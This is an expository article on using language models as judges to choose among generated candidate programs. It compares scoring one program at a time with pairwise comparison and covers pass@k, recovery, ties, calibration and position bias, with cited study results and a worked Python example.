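# Language models as judges for choosing among candidate programs: scoring one at a time versus comparing pairs

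## The problem of choosing one program from many without running it

Large language models write computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and their output is partly random. The same request, sent twice, usually produces two different programs, and one may work where the other fails. Many systems therefore generate a batch of programs for one task, called the candidate pool, and return only one. If nobody can run the candidates, a language model can act as a judge and choose one by reading them. The judge can score each program alone (pointwise scoring) or pick the better of two (pairwise comparison).

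### Why systems write many programs for one task

A language model is more likely to produce a correct program if it makes many attempts. In an early measurement of this effect, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested OpenAI's Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each problem has unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and check the results. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts each, at least one program passed the tests on 70.2% of them. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on issues from real software projects, where an open-weight model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

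The higher figure in each case counts a task as solved if any program in the pool passes. A user who wants one program benefits only if something picks out a correct one. Brown and colleagues therefore split success into coverage, the share of tasks for which a correct sample exists, and precision, how often the system can identify it. On mathematics problems, with no automatic checker, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the final answer, chosen by majority vote or by a trained scoring model, rose by less than one point, to 41.41% at best.

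*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves that more sampling cannot by itself show which answers are wrong. In its construction, all but one of a large number of possible answers are correct, and the model samples evenly from all of them, regardless of which one is wrong. Nearly every sample is therefore correct, but even a million samples give no information about which answer to avoid. That information has to come from a test, a proof checker, or a judge that knows something about the task.

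### Why a majority vote does not work on program text

For arithmetic problems, a system can simply sample many chains of reasoning and return the most frequent final number, a method known as self-consistency. The method needs answers that match exactly, as Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, and independently written programs seldom do. *Why Search When You Can Transfer?* (2026) gives the example of a Python loop over `range(n)` and one over `range(0, n)`, which do the same thing but count as different answers in a vote on text. *Divide-and-Conquer Meets Consensus* (2024) makes the more general point that programs describe logic rather than data, so their appearance does not show whether two of them are equivalent.

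One fix is to vote on program structure. Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, parsed each program into a syntax tree, standardised the variable names, removed the documentation strings and grouped programs with identical trees. They tested this with 50 candidates per problem on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems as HumanEval and about 80 times as many tests. The winning program was correct on 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9% of problems in three setups with different Gemini models. Their simplest baseline, which takes the first candidate that parses, scored 97.0%, 96.3% and 90.9%. The baseline comes from a single stored run per model, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the vote helped. Structural voting cannot group different algorithms that compute the same function, and short functions are presumably the easiest case for it.

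It works better to vote on behaviour, by running every candidate on the same inputs and favouring programs whose outputs agree with the others'. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, used this to raise a small Qwen model from 30.8% to 41.2% on competition problems, where a perfect choice among 64 samples would have given 48.9%. They also found that their models often agreed on wrong solutions, which limits any vote. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) groups programs by symbolic execution, which works through a program with symbols in place of concrete inputs. Both methods need a way to execute the code, concretely or symbolically.

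In a method closer to judging, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues put all the candidates into one prompt and asked a language model to pick the most consistent one. On database queries its picks were right 45.5% of the time, compared with 45.6% for a vote on execution results and 41.9% for a random pick. On notebook code its picks were right 30.1% of the time, which also matched the execution vote. So a model that only reads the programs can sometimes choose as well as a method that runs them. But the model only had to identify agreement among the candidates, which is easier than recognising a correct program that most of the others contradict.

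### When running the candidates is not an option

The most common obstacle is that no tests exist. The Codex paper gives the everyday example of an autocomplete tool that must show the user one completion and has no unit tests for it. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 42 studies of judging in software engineering, stresses the human effort needed to design a thorough test suite and configure an environment to run it in. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that selecting programs by running them is hard to scale, because it requires maintaining execution environments and running large numbers of solutions in them. Running untrusted code is also a security risk, so the Codex team built an isolated sandbox before testing anything.

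Programming contests show that a few tests may not be enough to choose one program. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that discarded about 99% of its samples by running the example tests printed with each problem. Tens of thousands of programs could still remain for many problems, but the rules it followed allowed only ten submissions. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues were limited to 50 submissions per problem at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the official system gives a verdict or a score but usually doesn't reveal an input on which the program failed.

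The judge in *MLE-World* (2026) can compare two machine-learning programs without running either one. It uses each program's code and the terminal output that a trained model predicts for it.

When execution is safe and takes little compute, a system should still run the programs, because running them provides evidence that reading alone does not. When Deng and colleagues gave a 35-billion-parameter model a sandbox for its own experiments, it found a breaking input for 40.6% of faulty programs, up from 16.1%, before any further training. A judge in the strict sense works from the text alone, and the question is how well it can choose without running anything.

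### Measuring a selector

Researchers grade a judge's choices afterwards, using hidden tests that the judge never sees to decide which candidates were correct. The baseline is pass@1, the share of tasks that a single candidate solves, because a random pick from the pool achieves the same rate on average. The upper limit is the oracle rate, or pass@N, which is the share of tasks for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. No selector can exceed it, because every candidate is wrong on the remaining tasks.

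Both are cases of one formula from the Codex paper. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them are correct, the chance that a random draw of k programs contains a correct one is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark figure is the average over tasks. The fraction is the chance that all k draws land among the n − c failures. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n; with k = n it gives 1 whenever any program is correct.

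To see how the measures relate, suppose a model writes four programs for each of 100 tasks, and a judge picks one per task.

| Tasks | Correct programs out of four | Solved by random choice, on average | Solved by the judge | Solved by the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 14 | 20 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | | 45 | 60 | 70 |

Pass@1 is 45%, the oracle rate is 70%, and the judge's picks solve 60%. Recovery expresses that result as a share of the available gain:

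$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{random}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random}} = \frac{60 - 45}{70 - 45} = 60\%$$

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) recommends reporting recovery alongside top-1 accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the best candidate in the pool. With pass-or-fail labels, any correct program counts as best, and it makes sense to leave out the 30 tasks that have none. Top-1 accuracy is then 60 out of 70, or 86%, but random choice already scores 64% on the same tasks because every candidate is correct on 30 of them. Those 30 tasks don't affect recovery, which is still 60% when computed on the 40 mixed tasks alone. However, recovery is unstable when the oracle solves only a few more tasks than random choice. Here one task more or less changes recovery by four percentage points, but if random choice solved 96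 tasks and the oracle 98, one task would change it by fifty. Recovery is negative when a judge does worse than chance.

Selectors vary widely in how much of the gap between a single attempt and an oracle they recover. The Codex paper tested a selector that needs no judge and picks the program to which the generating model gave the highest average log-probability per token. A fine-tuned Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, 44.5% with this rule and 77.5% with an oracle over 100 samples, a recovery of about 17%. For repository repairs with eight attempts each, Sunkaraneni and colleagues report 67.0% for a single attempt, 76.4% for the selector and 79.0% for the oracle, a recovery of 78.3%. The two recovery figures come from different tasks, models and pool sizes, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress.

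Correlation between scores and correctness across a benchmark is a poor substitute for these measures. Suppose the judge in the example gave 9 to every program for the thirty easy tasks, 5 to every program for the mixed ones and 2 to the rest. Its scores would correlate well with correctness across the 400 programs, but it would be choosing at random within each task. Landesberg found a milder case among chat answers, where a judge whose scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels had a recovery of only 21.0%.

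### Two formulations, three choices

The two judging methods took their familiar form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a study of chat assistants. In "pairwise comparison", the judge sees a question with two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. In "single answer grading", it scores one answer. The paper also identified drawbacks of both methods. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (8 programs make 28 pairs, 64 make 2,016), while single grades may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

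The terms "pointwise" and "pairwise" come from research on ranking documents, which also has "listwise" methods that rank a whole list at once. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) applied these terms to language models that sort search results. It argued that pointwise methods demand more than sorting requires, because they need scores from separate prompts to be comparable, while sorting needs only relative order.

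The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging combines three decisions that a designer can make separately. Two of them are how many programs the judge sees and what form its answer takes. He and colleagues separate these in their formal definition of a judge, which treats the type of evaluation as an input and the result (a grade, a ranking or a single best choice) as an output. A judge that sees two programs need not state a preference between them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the judge rates each answer separately under some prompts and gives a preference on a scale of two, three or five steps under others.

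Software can also use the judge's probabilities instead of its final answer. For example, suppose a judge on the five-step scale, which runs from 2 (first much better) to −2, gives probability 0.5 to "equal", 0.3 to "first better" and 0.2 to "first much better". Its most likely answer is a tie, but its average score is 0.7, which clearly favours the first program. The same method works when the judge sees only one program, where the score can be the probability of the word "Yes".

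The remaining decision is how to turn the judge's answers into one selection. With pointwise scores, the program with the highest score wins, and some rule must break ties. Pairwise comparisons need a tournament. *MLE-World* pairs neighbouring candidates and advances the winners, which takes three comparisons for four programs. Two scores can also be converted into a preference, and a set of preferences into a ranking. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) warns that the two methods may disagree. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second when it sees both. Its preferences may also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

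Experiments rarely vary these decisions one at a time. In CodeJudgeBench, for example, the pairwise judge must pick a winner, while the pointwise judge gives each program a score, typically from one to five, so two programs can easily tie. If the pairwise judge does better in such a test, it could be because it sees both programs together, because it can't declare a tie, or both.

### Correctness is not preference

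Zheng and colleagues wanted their judge to predict which answer people would like, and GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. Human preference may be the best standard for a travel blog post, but correctness is a better one for a program, and Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that the two can conflict. They say a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and use style only to decide between answers equal on both counts. Crowd workers short of time tend to depart from this order on hard material such as code, favouring answers that are longer or sound more plausible. CodeJudgeBench similarly distinguishes a program's functionality from its quality, meaning readability and style, which is closer to human taste.

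Results on predicting human preferences may not fully apply to choosing correct programs. Whether a program is correct does not depend on the program it is compared with. If both are correct or both are faulty, the choice between them does not matter, so a judge is useful only on pairs with one correct and one incorrect program. Preference data differs because people can prefer one of two good answers. A format that predicts chat votes well may therefore owe some of its success to distinctions that do not help pick a working program.

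Hidden tests also only approximate correctness, though they come closer. Deng and colleagues use 1,046 contest submissions that had passed the standard tests before other users found inputs that broke them. If the original tests had supplied the labels, a judge that correctly rejected one of these programs would have been marked wrong.

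## Scoring programs one at a time

A pointwise judge reads the task and one program at a time, in a new prompt for each candidate. For a task x with candidates c₁ to c_N, and a judge that gives program cᵢ the score s(x, cᵢ), the choice is the program with the highest score:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c_i} \; s(x, c_i)$$

If several programs share the highest score, the system usually picks one of them at random. The judge scores each program without access to the others.

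### The prompt and the reasoning

The simplest method is to ask the judge whether a program is correct. In 2025, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, gave judges a function's description, its signature and one implementation, and asked for a 1 if the implementation was correct and a 0 if not. They also tried a prompt that asked for a rationale and two that made the judge reason before answering, but these changes made little difference. They measured agreement with the tests by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-4-turbo, the best of their eight judges, kappa stayed between 0.15 and 0.21 on Java functions and between 0.05 and 0.11 on Python functions under all four prompts.

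Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models made more mistakes in judging code when they also had to explain their verdict and correct the program. They tested five models on over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. One prompt asked only for a yes or no on whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest also asked for a corrected program. The models often rejected correct code. In all these prompts the verdict came first, and because a language model writes from left to right, an explanation that follows the verdict cannot inform it. The result is a reason for caution about asking for justifications, but it has less bearing on judges that reason before they answer.

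Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found that the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, at medium effort, would write about 1,100 tokens of reasoning per program before answering, or roughly 18,000 for a pool of sixteen. They had it answer with a single token instead, which lowered its accuracy somewhat.

### Kinds of score

A single yes-or-no verdict allows only two scores. If the system asks the judge the same question m times and counts the yeses, there are m + 1 possible scores. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) does this for programs in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, and calls the result an "endorsement frequency rather than a probability of correctness". The two can differ because repeated votes average out the randomness in a judge's answers about one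 program but don't remove an error that the judge makes nearly every time. For example, if the judge overlooks a bug in nine readings out of ten, more votes bring the faulty program's score closer to 90%.

Other judges give a number on a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, with instructions on what to reward. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate code completions from 0 to 5 for relevance and from 0 to 5 for helpfulness. Completions by Mistral Medium 3.5 averaged a combined 9.22 out of 10 and those by GPT-5.5 averaged 6.11, although GPT-5.5 passed the hidden tests more often (43.5% of the time against 32.1%). The judge was not asked to rate correctness, so a system that selected programs by such a score would not be selecting for correct ones.

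A third option is a reward model, a language model trained to output one number instead of text. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, trained one on pairs of programs for the same task, where c⁺ passed every test and c⁻ failed at least one. The training uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores r into a probability that the first program is the better one:

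$$P(c^+ \succ c^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, c^+) - r(x, c^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A program that leads by two points, for example, has an 88% probability of being the correct one in the pair. Training adjusts the scores so that the correct program in each pair gets a high probability. The model learns from comparisons, but once trained it scores one program at a time.

When candidates were sampled while another model was in training, the program CodeScaler scored highest was correct 79.8% of the time. CodeScaler's own training pairs came from the same kind of run on the same set of problems, which makes this result less impressive, and recovery cannot be calculated without the rate for random choice. Gains were smaller in a test on other material, HumanEval-X, which is a version of HumanEval in several programming languages. With eight candidates per problem, selection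 by CodeScaler raised the share solved from 30.7% to 34.8% in Python and from 24.4% to 25.6% in JavaScript.

Another method is to fine-tune a small language model on programs labelled correct or incorrect, and use its confidence in the label as the score. The most detailed study of pointwise selection, discussed below, takes this approach.

### What separate scores make possible

Scoring programs one at a time takes one call per program. Sixteen programs need 16 calls, while comparing every pair would take 120, although some tournaments use fewer comparisons. The calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, and each prompt holds only one program. Scoring with a reward model is very fast. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.31 seconds per problem for scoring eight candidates, against 3.20 seconds for a method that writes and runs unit tests, and the two methods selected about equally well.

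A judge that sees one program at a time cannot favour a program for being shown first or second. Kumarappan and colleagues chose pointwise scoring for this reason. The scores can also be reused when candidates are added, so if sixteen programs have already been scored, adding a seventeenth takes only one more call.

Perhaps the most useful property of scoring programs one at a time is that it lets a system reject every candidate. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, 30 had no correct program. A comparison between two faulty programs still produces a winner, but a system with pointwise scores can set a minimum and, if no program reaches it, return nothing or generate more candidates.

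Setting a minimum score only works if scores mean the same thing from one task to the next. This is particularly difficult for reward models because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores for the same task, so adding 5 to every score on one task would change nothing in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single reward score has no meaning as a probability, and that any use that needs a probability requires an extra calibration step. A judge is calibrated if, among the programs to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are correct. A minimum score requires calibration, but picking the highest score does not, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the winner unchanged.

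Models asked directly for their confidence can be badly calibrated. *Functional Entropy* (2026) reports Brier scores on a set of database queries. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time would give 0.25. Five Gemini and GPT models all scored worse than that, between 0.37 and 0.55 when they stated their confidence, and between 0.26 and 0.49 when the measure was the probability they gave to their answer being true. A developer who wants to use a minimum score should therefore choose it using programs with known test results.

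### Ties at the top

Coarse scores often leave several programs tied for the highest score. If t programs tie and c of them are correct, picking one of the t programs at random gives a correct program with probability c/t.

Suppose a judge rates sixteen programs from 1 to 5, and six of the sixteen are correct.

| Score | Programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 or lower | 3 | 0 |

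Choosing at random from the whole pool succeeds 6/16 of the time, or 37.5%. Choosing at random among the eight programs rated 5 succeeds 5/8 of the time, or 62.5%. Since an oracle would always succeed here, the judge's recovery is 40%, even though it rated every correct program 4 or 5. A yes-or-no judge that accepted all thirteen programs in the top two rows would do worse, with a success rate of 6/13 (46%) and a recovery of 14%. If it rejected all sixteen, they would tie at zero and the choice would be random, so a judge can lose information by being too strict as well as too lenient.

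A finer scale helps only if it separates correct programs from faulty ones. If it broke the tie among the eight leading programs arbitrarily, the average success rate would stay at 5/8. If all eight were correct, the tie would not lower the success rate.

How often ties occur depends heavily on the format of the score. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score about 15,400 answers to general, non-coding instructions, with roughly four answers per prompt, and varied only that format.

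| Format | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Times the judge's pick matched the best answer by reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Random choice would have matched the reference, a set of earlier scores by GPT-4, 36% of the time. The 0–100 scale did best, even though the judges gave only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values and between 75% and nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five. It produced about as many ties as a scale with seven to ten equally used levels would have. The judges always gave their single most likely answer. Gondara and colleagues note that averaging repeated scores, or weighting scores by the judge's probabilities, would make the coarse formats nearly continuous.

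A common way to check judges is τ_b, a version of Kendall's rank correlation that corrects for ties. This correction can hide the problem that ties cause for a selector, which still has to pick one of the tied answers. Measured by τ_b, accept-or-reject was the best format for two of the three judges.

Ties should become more common as the pool grows. If a judge gives its top mark to 30% of programs, independently of one another, the chance that at least two out of four receive it is 35%. With sixteen programs the chance is 97%, and pools of code are often at least that large. Jiang and colleagues found that about half of pointwise judgments of code ended in a tie when scores ran from 1 to 5.

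Models differ in which part of the scale they use. On mathematical solutions rated from 1 to 10, *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that the scores of two Qwen judges clustered near 10, while two GPT-OSS judges used most of the scale. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that judges of code systematically underrated programs but put them in a reasonable order. A uniform bias like this harms selection only when it gives many programs the same score.

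### Why separate scores lack a common scale

Programs with different scores can still be in the wrong order, because the judge decides afresh in each call what counts as a fault and how much to deduct for it. Jin and Chen warn that models may infer constraints that do not exist, and Crupi and colleagues found judges rejecting correct functions for being inefficient. For example, a judge might take a point off a correct program because it doesn't check for empty input, which the task never mentions. In another call, it might read a faulty program that also lacks the check and not deduct anything for the missing check. The faulty program would then score higher, and nothing in the procedure would reveal that the judge had applied two different standards.

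Scores also reflect how hard the task is, so a judge can look accurate across a benchmark even if its scores don't help it choose between candidates for the same task. One chat judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but Landesberg found a correlation of only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

Campos and colleagues measured the same gap for code. They asked two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, whether their own programs were correct, and tested five ways of turning the response into a score. One used the probability of "Yes", and the others used the model's internal activations. Campos and colleagues then calculated how often a correct program scored higher than an incorrect one, which would be 50% by chance. When methods trained on one programming language scored programs in another, the rate was 67–81% for programs drawn from any task, but only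 58–64% for two programs written for the same task, which is the comparison that selection depends on. They conclude that such scores are better at finding tasks that need further checking than at choosing among candidates.

### A small model trained as a judge

Untrained judges performed poorly for a long time. In the 2025 study by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the incorrect Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. Smaller models did little better than chance. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota followed up in *Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (2026), asking whether training would help and whether a small generator with a small judge could then replace a much larger model.

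They collected 722 Java tasks from three benchmarks and had five small models write ten programs for each. After removing duplicates and incomplete programs, they labelled the rest by running them against the tests. They fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters as judges, using 19,484 labelled programs from 504 of the tasks, and kept 145 tasks for the final test. The judges saw the task description and the program, and learned to output 0 or 1.

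Kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 before training and from 0.45 to 0.57 after it. The best trained judge, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, scored slightly higher than the much larger GPT-4.1-mini, which reached 0.54 without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from catching more faulty programs. The share of faulty programs that Llama-3.2 3B wrongly accepted, for example, fell from 48% to 8%. However, all the judges also rejected more correct programs after training.

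To choose among candidates, Crupi and colleagues scored each program using the judge's confidence p in its verdict. A program judged correct scored p, and one judged incorrect scored 1 − p. This puts both kinds of verdict on one continuous scale and avoids most ties. They compared the best judge with a random pick, with the generator's own average log-probability per token, and with RankEF, an earlier ranking model whose training included error messages from running the code. The table shows the share of test tasks solved with ten candidates. Its last column shows the share solved in a single attempt by the largest model tested from the same family.

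| Generator | Random choice | Log-likelihood | RankEF | Fine-tuned judge | Larger model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 0.324 | 0.336 | 0.366 | 0.447 | 0.429 |
| OpenCoder 1.5B | 0.374 | 0.401 | 0.432 | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 3B | 0.377 | 0.397 | 0.452 | 0.521 | 0.487 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.189 | 0.221 | 0.331 | 0.406 | 0.316 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.424 | 0.433 | 0.430 | 0.472 | 0.543 |

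The judge beat all three other selectors for every generator. With Qwen2.5 Coder 3B, its choices solved 0.443 of the tasks with two candidates, 0.495 with five and 0.521 with ten, while random choice stayed at about 0.37. The small pair also did better than the larger model in four of five cases, though the difference for DeepSeek Coder was not statistically significant. Gemma gained least, which Crupi and colleagues attribute partly to the model often repeating the same program, leaving the judge less to choose from. The study gives no oracle rates, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain the judge missed.

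Adding judges did not help much. With Qwen as the generator, a second judge lowered the result from 0.521 to 0.495, and a third raised it only to 0.497. The researchers examined 223 faulty programs that the best judge had accepted and found that it had missed an error in the algorithm itself in 60% of them.

Llama's confidence was informative enough to set a minimum for accepting its verdicts. With a minimum of 0.9, more than 80% of its "correct" verdicts and about 90% of its "incorrect" ones were right, but a quarter of the programs received no verdict. Each small model runs on a graphics card costing about $300, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model needs one costing about $17,500. The small pair was slower, though. It took 19.7 seconds to write and judge ten candidates on a mid-priced card, while the large model took 6.7 seconds for one attempt.

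These are strong results for pointwise selection, but the conditions were favourable. All the code was Java, and the training programs came from the same benchmarks and the same five generators as the test programs.

### Harder tasks and unfamiliar code

Experiments by Campos and colleagues suggest that trained scorers lose some of their advantage on code unlike their training data. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 88% of the time in the programming language it was trained on, and 79% of the time in another. Scoring by the model's probability of answering "Yes", which needs no training, stayed at about 76%. For gpt-oss, the probe fell from 86% to 69%, no better than the untrained score. A fine-tuned judge might lose less accuracy than a probe, but a company that trains one on its existing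 code should test it again when the code changes.

The type of task also matters. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, Qwen3-Coder's verdicts had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on correct and incorrect programs) of 74%. This fell to 58% on BigCodeBench, where programs have to call software libraries. Qwen3-Coder accepted 72% of the BigCodeBench programs, although only 40% passed the tests. These rates imply that about 46% of the programs it accepted were correct, so acceptance was only weak evidence that a program was correct. On LiveCodeBench, 55% of all programs were correct, compared with 76% of those it accepted. The other model was too strict on LiveCodeBench, accepting only 45% of its programs when 80% were correct.

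This kind of judging seems to work less well on harder problems in general. *Benchmarking Code Verification Strategies with LLMs-as-a-judge* also found that models struggle to predict whether solutions to harder coding problems are correct, and that combining the prediction with generated tests gave better results. The two models in the experiments by Campos and colleagues were of moderate size and answered without reasoning, so a stronger judge that reasons first would probably do better.

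## Comparing two programs at a time

A pairwise judge receives two candidate programs in one prompt, so it can apply the same standard to both. If neither program checks for empty input, for example, the judge can disregard that omission when choosing between them.

### From prompt to verdict

The prompt contains the task description, the two programs under neutral labels such as A and B, and instructions for comparing them. One typical prompt, from *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026), has the judge write its own solution to the task, compare each program with that solution, look for mistakes, and then say whether A or B is better. Software finds this verdict in the judge's answer and matches the label to the candidate.

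The judge can write its own solution first, which gives it something concrete to check the programs against. However, a mistake in that solution could lead the judge to reject a correct program. Both candidates are already in the judge's prompt when it writes the solution, so it may copy an error from one of them.

A reference solution can also come from another model. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, as a judge on the mathematics and code pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. Its accuracy was 77.1% when it gave a verdict directly, 85.7% when the prompt included an answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 96.1% when it reasoned before its verdict without a reference answer.

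A judge comparing two programs can also rate each one, rather than only name the better one. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) told the judge to trace both programs mentally on test cases, including edge cases, and then rate each from 1 to 10. The program with the higher rating wins, and equal ratings count as a tie.

Some judges often fail to reach a verdict. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only about half of the pairs of generated programs, often because it reached its length limit before finishing. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, gave a usable verdict about 99% of the time. A system therefore needs a rule for missing verdicts, such as asking again or recording a tie.

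### What a contrast can expose

Suppose the task is to return `True` if two numbers at different positions in a list add up to a target, and the judge compares these two programs.

```python
# Program A
def has_pair(nums, target):
    seen = set()
    for x in nums:
        if target - x in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(x)
    return False

# Program B
def has_pair(nums, target):
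    seen = set(nums)
    for x in nums:
        if target - x in seen:
            return True
    return False
```

Program A checks each number only against earlier ones. Program B puts all the numbers into the set before checking any of them, so a number can pair with itself. For the list `[3, 8]` and the target 6, the right answer is `False`, but B returns `True`. The two programs agree on many other inputs.

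A judge that reads only B has to find this case without a hint, while one that reads both programs can see that they fill the set at different times and check whether this ever changes the result. If two programs return different results for an input that has only one correct result, at least one of them is wrong, so each difference between the programs is a good place to look for a bug. Comparing programs gives no such help with a bug they share.

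Comparing two programs can also make differences in running time stand out. A third program might use two nested loops to test every pair of numbers. It would always return the right answer, but for a list of 100,000 numbers it might have to test almost five billion pairs, while A goes through the list once. If the task has a time limit, the slow program fails, but a judge reading it alone may check only that the logic is correct.

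Singh and colleagues give examples from programming contests in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote sixteen programs per problem and also judged them. In one problem, which involved assigning elements to groups by divisibility, four programs were correct. When the judge scored programs separately, it gave twelve of them 10 out of 10, including nine incorrect ones. A random pick among those twelve would be correct 25% of the time, the same as a random pick from all sixteen. The program selected by separate scoring used nested loops and was too slow. Comparing pairs selected a correct program with a faster algorithm.

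In another problem, a faulty program checked the last character of a substring instead of the one after it. Fifteen of the sixteen programs, including this one, scored 10 out of 10. The faulty program was chosen because it came first in the list, although a random choice among the tied programs would have picked a correct one 14 times out of 15. Pairwise comparison ranked both faulty programs in the pool last.

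Singh and colleagues also describe cases in which comparison did worse than separate scoring. One task was to find the largest integer that appears in exactly one stretch of a given length within a list. Only one of the sixteen programs was correct, and comparison ranked it last. The top-ranked program counted an integer twice if it appeared twice in the same stretch. Separate scoring gave all sixteen programs 10 out of 10 and selected the correct one only because it came first in the list of programs.

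A judge can also identify a difference between two programs but misjudge which one it counts against. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the task was to turn every number in a list into the same palindrome with the smallest total change. One program tried only the thousand palindromes closest to the median, while the other tried them all. Qwen3-4B identified this difference and labeled the exhaustive program correct but inefficient. It chose that program, which had failed the tests, over the other, which had passed.

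### Ties, and pairs with no right choice

Some prompts force the judge to choose A or B, and others also allow a tie. Forcing a choice helps only if the judge has some information about the pairs it would otherwise call ties. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs, each with one correct and one faulty program. It picks the correct program in 50 pairs and the faulty one in 20, and declares 30 ties. If the system breaks the ties at random, it selects the correct program in 65 pairs on average. If the judge has to choose instead, and gets 18 of those 30 pairs right, the total rises to 68. If it chooses by something unrelated to correctness, such as position, the total stays at about 65.

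Forcing the judge to choose also hides which verdicts were close to guesses. If the judge can declare a tie, the system can respond by asking again or consulting a stronger judge. The system can also ask the same judge several times and record a tie unless one program wins a clear majority.

Neither format shows whether a program is correct. A tie may mean that both programs are correct, both are faulty, or the judge can't tell. Pairs of two correct or two faulty programs are common. The table shows the 120 possible pairs in a pool of sixteen programs.

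| Correct programs in the pool | Pairs with one correct program | Both faulty | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 91 | 1 |
| 6 | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| 12 | 48 | 6 | 66 |

Singh and colleagues told the judge to prefer the more robust program if both seemed correct. This preference may be useful to a developer, but it doesn't affect how often the system returns a correct program. If both programs are faulty, a system that only counts wins gives the winner as much credit as if it had beaten a correct program.

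The prompt could let a pairwise system reject a whole pool by offering "both faulty" as a verdict, but the judge would then have to assess each program individually, which comparison was meant to avoid. Benchmarks can hide the problem of pairs with no right choice. Every pair in CodeJudgeBench, for example, has one correct and one incorrect program, so a judge's accuracy there doesn't measure how it handles other pairs.

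### Position bias

Many judges have position bias, meaning they favour a program because it comes first or second. The standard test is a position swap, in which the judge is given the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge picks A the first time, it should pick B after the swap, because the same program is now labelled B. If it declares a tie the first time, it should do so again.

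Many judges fail this test, at least on material other than code. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on chatbot answers containing advertising. The swap changed the outcome 31.4% of the time on average, and 24.4% for the most consistent judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

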